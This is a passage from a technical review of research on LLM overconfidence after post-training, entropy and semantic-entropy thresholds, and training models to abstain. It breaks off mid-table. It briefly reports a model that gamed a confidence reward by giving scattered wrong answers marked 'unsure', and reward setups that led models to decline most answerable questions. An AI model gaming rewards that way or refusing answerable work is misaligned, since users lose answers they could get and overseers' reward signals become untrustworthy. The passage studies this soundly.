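Huang and colleagues gave five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They took each model's greedy answer and called an error confident if its sequence confidence was at least 0.95. For example, a post-trained Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a sequence confidence of 0.992. The first-token entropy was 0.038 nats, so the answer would be accepted under almost any entropy threshold.

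The table gives their counts and ECE values, along with the error rates that follow from the counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Error rate among confident answers, base | Error rate among confident answers, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
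| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident right answers also increased, but by a much smaller factor, rising from 1,406 to 4,996 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. A system that kept its threshold at 0.95 after switching to the post-trained version would answer 25% of the questions instead of 6%, and its selective risk would rise from 3% to 11%.

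Besides raising confidence, post-training seems to make it worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, at least among the most confident answers. If post-training had raised every confidence by the same amount, the AUROC would be unchanged, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and a stricter threshold would solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues kept only the most certain 70% of the post-trained Mistral-7B's confident answers, which covered about 17% of all questions, 20.9% were still wrong. Only 3.9% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, though they covered 11% of the questions. The post-trained model's error rate fell so slowly as the threshold tightened that it would be unlikely to get near 4% at 11% coverage.

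The size of the increase is uncertain because Huang and colleagues report two sets of counts that do not match. In their main results, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 after post-training, a factor of 35. In their breakdown by question set, they rise from 92 to 924, a factor of 10, and the error rate among the post-trained model's confident answers is 8% rather than 26%. The accuracy figures also conflict, with LLaMA-3.1-8B falling from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training in the main results but rising on both PopQA and TriviaQA in the breakdown. Confident errors increase at least tenfold for every model in both sets of results, so the increase itself is not in doubt, but operators can't rely on any single multiplier.

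*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) provides independent evidence by comparing three base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training lowered the entropy over the answer options and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in all nine combinations of model and question set. Entropy was divided by its maximum, so 1 means an even spread. On MMLU, a set of academic and professional questions, Qwen2.5-7B's entropy dropped from 0.430 to 0.131 and its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213, while its accuracy stayed at about 72%. Llama-3.1-8B changed much less on the same questions, with its ECE rising from 0.005 to 0.059.

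### How much the chat format contributes

A post-trained model normally receives questions in a chat template, which adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The template itself could make the model more confident. To test this, Huang and colleagues compared a base model given two worked examples, the post-trained model with its chat template, and the post-trained model with a prompt containing only the question and a cue for the answer.

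| Model | Base model | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the template eliminated 529 of the 619 confident errors that LLaMA-3-8B had gained over its base model, or 85%. The share was 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. These counts do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase.

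Even these shares are unreliable, because the prompts differ in more than the template. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but the version they print lacks the worked examples and the instruction to reply with only a name. Without these, a model may write longer replies, which would lower its sequence confidence even if the template had no effect.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison on MMLU. Six base models and their post-trained versions received the same plain prompt, and the post-trained versions were then tested again with the chat template. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 after post-training and 0.220 with the template, so the change in weights accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase. The questions were multiple-choice,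 so the models only had to produce a letter and had little room to vary their wording. The template's share of the increase is still unknown for free answers.

### Which stage of training raises confidence

The Tülu 3 developers started from Llama-3.1-8B and published the model after every stage of post-training. Huang and colleagues ran each version on all 22,267 questions. Answers averaged about three tokens for every version, so length cannot explain the differences. The last column gives the average gap between the two highest logits at the first token.

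| Stage | Confident errors | Error rate among confident answers | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% | 1.26 |
| After imitating example answers | 258 | 8.0% | 1.47 |
| After preference training | 621 | 11.6% | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5% | 2.02 |

A gap of 1.26 makes the top token about 3.5 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 2.02 makes it 7.5 times as probable. Every stage widened the gap and added confident errors. The imitation stage had the largest relative effect, quadrupling confident errors, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model was still fairly well calibrated after that stage when its answers were grouped by meaning. These findings are compatible because confident right answers also doubled.

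A second lineage, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Its first-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after imitation and to 0.70 after preference training. But the base model answered in about three tokens, while Zephyr used 30 to 40. When a reply is a full sentence, its first token is often a word such as "The", so part of the fall may reflect a more consistent writing style rather than greater certainty about the fact.

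Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards only a correct final answer, so a model can get full reward by putting all its probability on one correct solution, and keeping some on alternatives adds no reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's confidence as they trained it on mathematics problems. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. In the confidence bins where it was overconfident, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

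That experiment used mathematics for both training and testing, so it does not show that recalled facts behave the same way. For facts, the evidence on this stage of training comes from the last step of the Tülu lineage, where confident errors rose by 37%. That is one model, and other developers' training may raise confidence by more or less.

### Why preference training might keep widening the gap

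In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the form of preference training that Huang and colleagues analyse, each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, and the training compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. Let Δ be the increase, since the start, in the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

−log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

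and β is a constant, often 0.1. Write *m* for βΔ. Training pushes *m* upwards with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). That force is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when *m* reaches 2, and 0.018 when it reaches 4. It never becomes zero, so the loss always favours a wider margin between the replies.

Huang and colleagues argue that this does the most damage where the model lacks the fact. The frozen copy then gives both replies about the same low probability, and the model has no knowledge favouring either reply. It can still reduce the loss by enlarging the logits that favour the preferred reply, which drives the top probability towards 1 and the entropy towards 0. Imitation also raises the probability of the token in each example, but people word the same thing in many ways, so different examples raise different tokens and keep the probabilities spread out.

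The mathematics gives the direction of the push but not its size, which shrinks quickly as the margin grows. It also applies to the preference pairs used in training, and a search found only one test question among them, so any effect on the confident errors in the test would have to carry over from unrelated prompts. A model can also widen the margin by making the rejected reply less likely, without concentrating its probability on a single token.

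The experiments support a modest version of the argument. Huang and colleagues trained an already post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs. Confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,630 after one pass over the pairs (1,641 in another of their tables) and to 2,409 after eight. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in its logit gap. The large rise in the Tülu lineage came from a full-scale preference stage applied to a model trained only by imitation, so the starting point and the amount of training both seem to matter.

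### Capping the margin

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to stop rewarding the model once the margin is wide enough. Their loss replaces *m* with the smaller of *m* and a cap:

cap = M₀ exp(−γH / log V)

H is the frozen copy's entropy at the first token, V is the size of the vocabulary, and the main experiments use M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1. If the frozen copy is certain, the cap is 3.8. If its entropy is 3 nats and the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, the cap is 2.85. Once a pair's margin reaches the cap, that pair stops changing the model, which happens sooner when the frozen copy is unsure. The cap applies to the margin between two whole replies, so it limits the gap between the top two tokens only indirectly.

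| Passes over the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% compares the cap with standard training after eight passes, when standard training did the most harm. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, and with the cap it made 3% fewer after eight passes and 8% fewer after ten. The cap therefore prevents most of the damage from repeated training but does not undo the effects of earlier post-training. The model still made far more confident errors than the base model's 63 or 97.

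The cap's effect on how entropy ranks answers may matter more to an operator than the lower count. Among answers with a sequence confidence of at least 0.95, entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.686 in the starting model, 0.615 after standard DPO, and 0.781 with the cap. An entropy threshold would therefore work better on the capped model's confident answers, but only a developer can apply the cap because it requires retraining.

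### What an entropy threshold still removes

Huang and colleagues also tested entropy thresholds on unmodified models. They collected 4,422 confident answers, half of them right and half wrong, and required the threshold to keep at least 97% of the right ones. Their summary says the threshold removed 4.8% of the errors from LLaMA-3-8B. In their detailed results, that figure is for the Tülu model after preference training, with 99.0% of right answers kept. For three other post-trained models, the threshold removed 7.4% to 8.3% of the errors and kept 97.7% to 98.7% of the right answers.

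The effect is small partly because of the test's design. The test includes only answers with a sequence confidence of at least 0.95, which excludes the easy cases, wrong answers with visibly high entropy. In a three-token answer, that confidence requires the first token to have a probability of at least 0.86. Right and wrong answers therefore lie in the same narrow range, and a threshold that keeps 97% of the right ones can only be at the very edge of that range. An uninformative score would withhold errors and right answers at the same rate. The Tülu threshold withheld 4.8% of the errors and 1% of the right answers, so the score was informative even in this test.

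Looser thresholds removed many more confident errors, but they also removed confident right answers. With fixed cut-offs set without the 97% requirement, the rule withheld 28% of the confident errors and 12% of the confident right answers in Qwen3-8B, 42% and 17% in Mistral-7B, and 60% and 33% in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The appendix on selective abstention drops the artificial balance and uses every answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. Mistral-7B gave 5,537 such answers, of which 74.6% were right. Declining the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy to 77.7%. The same rule raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3% on 6,965 answers. The rule looks better in the counts of removed answers than in these accuracy gains, which Huang and colleagues describe as a hard ceiling. It removed about 420 of Mistral's 1,400 errors and 690 of its 4,130 right answers. For Qwen, it removed about 670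 of 1,820 errors and 720 of 5,140 right answers. With a penalty of 2 points for each error, both models would score higher using the rule.

None of these tests covers the errors with sequence confidence below 0.95, which are the great majority. The main counts allow a rough calculation of what a threshold would do for sequence confidence, though not for entropy. On the post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.95 withholds 11,494 of 12,090 errors (95%) and 51% of the right answers, and selective risk falls from 54% to 11%. On Qwen3-14B, the weakest case, it withholds 84% of the errors and 30% of the right answers, and selective risk falls from 56% to 23%. After post-training, a threshold can still remove most errors, but it can no longer achieve a very low error rate because the remaining errors are mixed in with the right answers the model is most confident in.

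### Conflicting results on semantic entropy

Semantic entropy might catch some of these errors, but Huang and colleagues state that its AUROC is 0.78 on base models and 0.51, barely above chance, on post-trained ones. Phillips and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Gabriel and Wang tested a closely related measure, agreement in meaning, on the same two question sets as Huang and colleagues and found AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87.

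The choice of answers is the most likely explanation. Huang and colleagues give the 0.51 in a passage about resampling confident errors. They don't state which questions it covers, and it isn't in any of their tables. The tables show how well agreement among ten samples separates 500 confident errors from 500 confident right answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. When they resampled confident errors at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time and Qwen 72%, while the right answer appeared at most 7% of the time.

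A score can be useless on confident answers and still do well overall, because few pairs of a right and a wrong answer contain two confident ones. In the post-trained Mistral-7B, 45% of right answers and 10.5% of wrong ones reached a confidence of 0.95, so both answers were that confident in only about 5% of all right-wrong pairs. If semantic entropy ranked these confident pairs at random, its AUROC over all answers would be less than 0.03 lower than if it ranked them perfectly. An AUROC near 0.51 on confident answers is therefore compatible with one near 0.8 on all answers.

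Other differences between the studies are too small to account for the gap. Huang and colleagues graded answers by matching names against a list, while Gabriel and Wang used a language model, but occasional grading mistakes would not lower an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.51. All the prompts asked for brief answers, and both teams sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) also reports AUROC values near 0.51, without selecting for confidence. It used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions that a model may repeat in every sample. On the full set of 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, and in half of the 24 subject categories it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The grades are somewhat noisy because the language model that assigned them agreed only moderately with the answer key. These results show that entropy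 of either kind can fail on misconceptions, but they are weak evidence about ordinary trivia.

Liu also measured how often all ten samples mean the same thing, which makes semantic entropy zero whether the answer is right or wrong. This happened on 1% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. Among other post-trained models, the rate was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 4.0% for Zephyr and 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model. The rate also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's main experiment, all the answers fell into one group on 40% of questions when the method compared overlapping word pairs, and on 79% when it compared numerical representations of meaning. An operator considering semantic entropy can measure this rate on a particular model without an answer key. If it is high, the extra samples will add little information, while token entropy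 will at least still differ from one answer to the next.

### Errors on facts the model can recall

A model sometimes comes close to the right answer but gives a wrong one with high confidence. Asked in which country the Battle of Waterloo took place, a post-trained Qwen3-8B answered "France" with a sequence confidence of 0.989. Huang and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers, which shows what each layer would have predicted. "Belgium" ranked second in a middle layer but had dropped to 18th just before the end. Across 500 confident errors per model, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 16 or 42 on PopQA, which covers more obscure facts.

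A high rank suggests, but does not prove, that the model has some trace of the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge more directly. They asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, after showing the model three worked examples. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and as unknown if none did. For three base models, about 66% of TriviaQA questions counted as known, compared with 32% of those in Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between known and unknown.

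They then asked the known questions again with other prompts. Some included instructions to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and some described a weak student taking a test, with deliberate spelling mistakes. A fourth group copied ordinary requests for help. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Even instructions to be truthful led to errors. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after a request for answers that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

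The new prompts contained one worked example instead of three, so some of these errors may come from the missing examples and not the new wording. Grading mistakes account for fewer of them. Simhi and colleagues read 40 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right.

To check whether the two groups of errors differ, they steered the model's activations. They separately averaged the activations behind right answers and those behind errors, then added the difference to 48 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The higher rate on known facts supports separating the two groups, although steering left most of those errors uncorrected.

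Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: first-token probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as certain if the model's certainty passed a threshold chosen to separate right answers from errors as well as possible. Between 9% and 43% of errors on known facts were certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. Errors on known facts were uncommon, however. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, about 9% of known questions led to an error, and 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, or fewer than 4 in 100 known questions.

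The word "certain" is also weaker here than in the work of Huang and colleagues. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used a first-token probability of about 0.5 as the threshold for Mistral-7B. About 20% of the base model's errors on known facts were above that threshold, while 20% of the post-trained model's were above 0.9. The earlier study used only two unusual prompts, a child asking for help with homework and the weak student, so the later one is better evidence that ordinary requests cause such errors.

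When Simhi and colleagues compared different sets of prompts on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of errors of the same size. A model tends to get the same facts wrong with high confidence however the question is phrased, so it is risky to treat agreement across phrasings as a sign that an answer is right.

Uncertainty scores and special prompts caught few of these errors, even when they worked well on errors in general. Correctness probes did better. Simhi and colleagues improved theirs by making confident errors on known facts 65% of the training examples. The probe then caught 1 to 5 percentage points more of these errors than other methods did, a small gain for the extra labelling. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage for probes in general. On balanced sets of confident answers, their probes reached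 AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 in the middle and late layers of a Mistral-7B model that had gone through ten passes of preference training. The model's activations evidently still contain information about errors that its output probabilities have mostly lost.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A system can also show the model its answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right, instead of measuring entropy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed each of the four options of an MMLU question either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence in that option. Because they tested every option, the model had not necessarily chosen the answer attributed to it.

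The six post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Deference to the user alone would have produced the opposite pattern. Since only one of the four options can be right, the confidences should add up to 100%, but they totaled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

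The effect also appears on questions without multiple-choice options and in larger models. On a version of MMLU without options, the average differences were 8, 17 and 20 points. For GPT-5.2 on the original questions, they were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method.

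This trick does not affect token entropy, which the system computes while the model writes the answer. It is also unclear whether the trick would improve abstention. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and did not report AUROC, and their plots show little separation between right and wrong answers under either framing. If the new framing lowers all confidences about equally, an operator could get the same result by raising the threshold.

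## Interventions that make the model itself act on its uncertainty

An entropy threshold is applied outside the model, but a model can also decline a question itself by writing "I don't know". This requires no access to the model's output probabilities, but it gives the operator no threshold to adjust. To make the model decline more or less often, the operator must change the prompt, train the model further or modify its activations.

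Under greedy decoding, a model declines only if the first token of the refusal is more probable than every token that could begin an answer. High entropy over the answers makes this easier, because no single answer has much probability. But it does not make a refusal likely, since a model can spread its probability over four towns and still give almost none to "I don't know".

### Whether models use their confidence when they decline

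In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase test of the link between confidence and abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test, so the models only had to reply with a number.

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, which closely tracks entropy with so few options, and rescaled it to match accuracy on 1,000 separate questions. Phase 2 repeated the 1,000 test questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

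GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and did so more often when its Phase 1 confidence had been low. At 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and each further 10 points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of looking up the fact.

However, GPT-4o's refusals lowered its error rate only slightly, even though they depended on its confidence. It got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer, and 30.9% of those it chose to answer in Phase 2. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. If that figure also holds for the Phase 2 questions, and the confidence scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, using a confidence threshold to select the same number of questions would have left about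 6% of the answers wrong.

Phase 3 provides the causal evidence. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 of Gemma's correct answers where the best option was far more probable than abstaining and 25 where the gap was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations to steer Gemma on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without steering, 7.0% with the strongest steering towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering away from it. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the answer options, and 26% to a change in how often Gemma abstained at a given confidence.

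The 67% figure is partly circular because the measure meant to explain the abstentions includes the probability of the abstention option, and under greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when that option is the most probable. That probability also helped select the examples used for the intervention. The experiment shows that this direction in the activations controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents the chance of being right. Selective risk hardly changed with how often Gemma answered. It was 41% when Gemma answered a third of the questions and 46% when it answered 93%. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 on these questions, so no abstention rule based on that confidence could have done much better.

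In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence privately and answer only if it exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the same instructions, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

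The models' token probabilities do not fully explain their refusals. Kumaran and colleagues asked each model, in a separate call, how sure it was of its Phase 1 answer. This stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after accounting for those probabilities. An operator therefore can't assume that the questions a model declines are the ones with the highest entropy. The multiple-choice format also makes declining unusually easy because it lists the abstention option beside the answers, whereas in a free reply the model has to produce the refusal unprompted.

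### Amplifying the parts of a network that favour refusal

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the model components that determine whether a reply opens with an answer or a refusal. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary fact.

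For each question, they took the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know". The sign of this difference matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. They then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, and trained the gates to raise the difference on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

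Nguyen and colleagues next applied pressure to all the gates, first to open and then to close. A component whose gate stayed shut under pressure to open favours refusal, and one whose gate stayed open under pressure to close favours answering. Together these components made up 2% to 12% of each network, with a median of 5.2%. Those that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the later push towards refusal is too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering.

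Multiplying the output of the refusal components by up to three made the ten models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7% on average, down from 29.6%) but refuse more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Amplifying the other group had the opposite effect, and both patterns held in every model. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of correct decisions would rise only from 69.2% to 69.4%. Amplification therefore changes how often the models refuse, much as moving a threshold would, but barely improves their choice of which questions to refuse.

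Training a small classifier on these components' outputs was more useful than amplifying the components. The classifier made the correct decision 81.4% of the time and refused only 12.7% of answerable questions. However, it is again a rule outside the model, and it needs questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. Semantic entropy did badly on the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.86 for the classifier. These results don't directly measure wrong answers to answerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues leave outside their study.

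### Fine-tuning on the model's own semantic entropy

Training can also teach a model to decline questions when its entropy is high. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) first have the model answer each training question once at a temperature of 0.1 to get its standard answer. They then sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it is the model's standard answer. They then fine-tune the model on these targets.

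Suppose the ten answers about the painter's birthplace fall into groups of four, three, two and one. The semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, so with a threshold of 1 nat the model learns to decline. If they fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80 nats and the model learns to repeat its standard answer, which reinforces the error if that answer is wrong.

Choosing the entropy threshold requires an answer key, even though creating the labels does not. Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate model at each of nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 nats, and kept the one that did best on graded validation questions. They used Llama-3-8B and 2,000 training questions from each of several datasets, including TriviaQA.

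They measured success by the distance from a perfect model, which answers everything correctly. If *I* and *C* are the numbers of wrong and right answers to *D* questions, the distance is

√((I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²)

A model that answers everything has a distance equal to its error rate, and one that declines everything has a distance of 0.71. The table compares the method with R-Tuning, which teaches the model to decline the questions it got wrong, and R-Tuning-U, which uses the entropy of the exact wording rather than of the meaning.

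| Test | Original model | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, same question set | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Short answers, other question sets | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 |
| Full sentences, same question set | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
| Full sentences, other question sets | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 |

Tjandra and colleagues describe their largest gain as a 30.1% reduction in hallucination rates. The figure measures a drop in accuracy-engagement distance, from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U to 0.364 with their method, and R-Tuning-U had made the model worse than the original. Compared with the original model, the distance fell by 4% for full sentences and 8% for short answers. Because the distance is a single number, it also doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer errors or how much coverage was lost.

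The method did less well in a later test. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied it to Llama3-8B using ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. The share of new ParaRel questions that the model answered correctly fell only from 48.8% to 45.9%. On TriviaQA the share fell from 68.4% to 24.0%, and on Natural Questions from 37.1% to 9.4%, largely because the model now refused questions it could answer. The refusals may have spread much further than in the original study because ParaRel is narrower than the question sets used there.

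Reinforcement learning on the same entropy labels reduced accuracy less, leaving 47.3% of TriviaQA answers correct. An and Xu got a better result by judging each answer separately. Their model writes ten answers to a question and marks each "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least half the answers share its meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. The system treats "unsure" as an abstention. With this reward, 61.7% of TriviaQA answers were both right and marked "sure".

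That result also required a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model learned to give scattered wrong answers and mark them "unsure", which earned the full confidence reward but left almost nothing to show the user.

### Rewards for declining

Most methods that directly reward abstention give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right, as Chow's formula implies for a penalty of 1. Its alternative gives +1 for declining when all the model's sampled attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed. The threshold is still 50%, but at the extremes the incentive to make the better choice is twice as strong.

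In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with several methods and also tested it on TriviaQA without further training. The coverage and selective risk in the table are calculated from their counts of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions.

| Method | Natural Questions: right | Coverage | Selective risk | TriviaQA: right | Coverage | Selective risk |
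|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 94.0% | 58.8% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 27.5% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 55.4% | 64.1% | 13.6% |
| Preference training (RLKF) | 28.7% | 69.3% | 58.6% | 57.6% | 76.8% | 25.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 100% | 43.7% | 76.8% | 100% | 23.2% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 61.4% | 67.7% | 9.3% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 59.4% | 28.1% | 67.9% | 76.5% | 11.2% |

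Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed the older forms of training in the two comparisons where coverage was nearly equal. On Natural Questions, the model trained with fixed rewards answered slightly more questions than the R-Tuning model, with a selective risk of 25% instead of 43%. On TriviaQA, the models trained with KARL and with preference training both answered about 77% of questions, with selective risks of 11% and 25%, respectively.

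KARL and the fixed rewards have different coverage, so the better choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 5.2 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, this is an improvement only when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. On TriviaQA, the break-even penalty is 2.8 points.

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy on Natural Questions to 56.3%, while the fixed rewards left it at 34.9%. With the fixed rewards, the model therefore missed some questions it could have learned to answer.

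Gao and colleagues trace the loss to an "abstention trap". Training compares groups of replies to the same question. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals always score higher. The model then declines more and more, until every reply in a group is a refusal, leaving no difference to learn from. With the fixed rewards, Qwen2.5-7B ended up declining 83% of Natural Questions and answering 12% correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives both the trap and the vanishing training signal from a theory of error-penalised learning. Other teams had reported them as engineering problems.

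KARL avoids the trap by starting with a stage that, on part of the data, rewards only right answers, so refusals earn no more than errors. It also addresses a weakness of R-Tuning and semantic-entropy fine-tuning, which label every question before training. Training changes what the model can answer, so some of those labels become outdated and the model keeps learning to decline questions it could now get right. KARL checks the model's current replies at every step, penalising refusal if any of them is right and rewarding it if none is. Later training that changes the model's knowledge can still make the learned refusals out of date.

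The size of the reward for declining also matters. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A reward of 0.3 for declining cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%. The model answered 58% of the questions, and 18% of those answers were wrong. The same reward made the two-billion-parameter Granite model decline every question, whereas a reward of −0.25 made it decline only 7%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

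On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to abstain from rewards alone. Before training, it declined only about 3 problems in 10,000, so there were almost no refusals to reward. It did learn to abstain when it was first trained to imitate refusals on a randomly chosen 30% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

### Incentives stated in the prompt

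Prompting requires no training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a single prompt to tell the model to state its confidence, that it will score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and to follow five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined, they made it guess to find out whether the refusal had prevented an error.

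They compared the prompt on PopQA with two external rules that had the same coverage. One rule withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence, and the other withholds those with the lowest sequence confidence. The table shows selective risk, with a dash where a service did not supply token probabilities.

| Model | Coverage | I-CALM prompt | Stated confidence | Sequence confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
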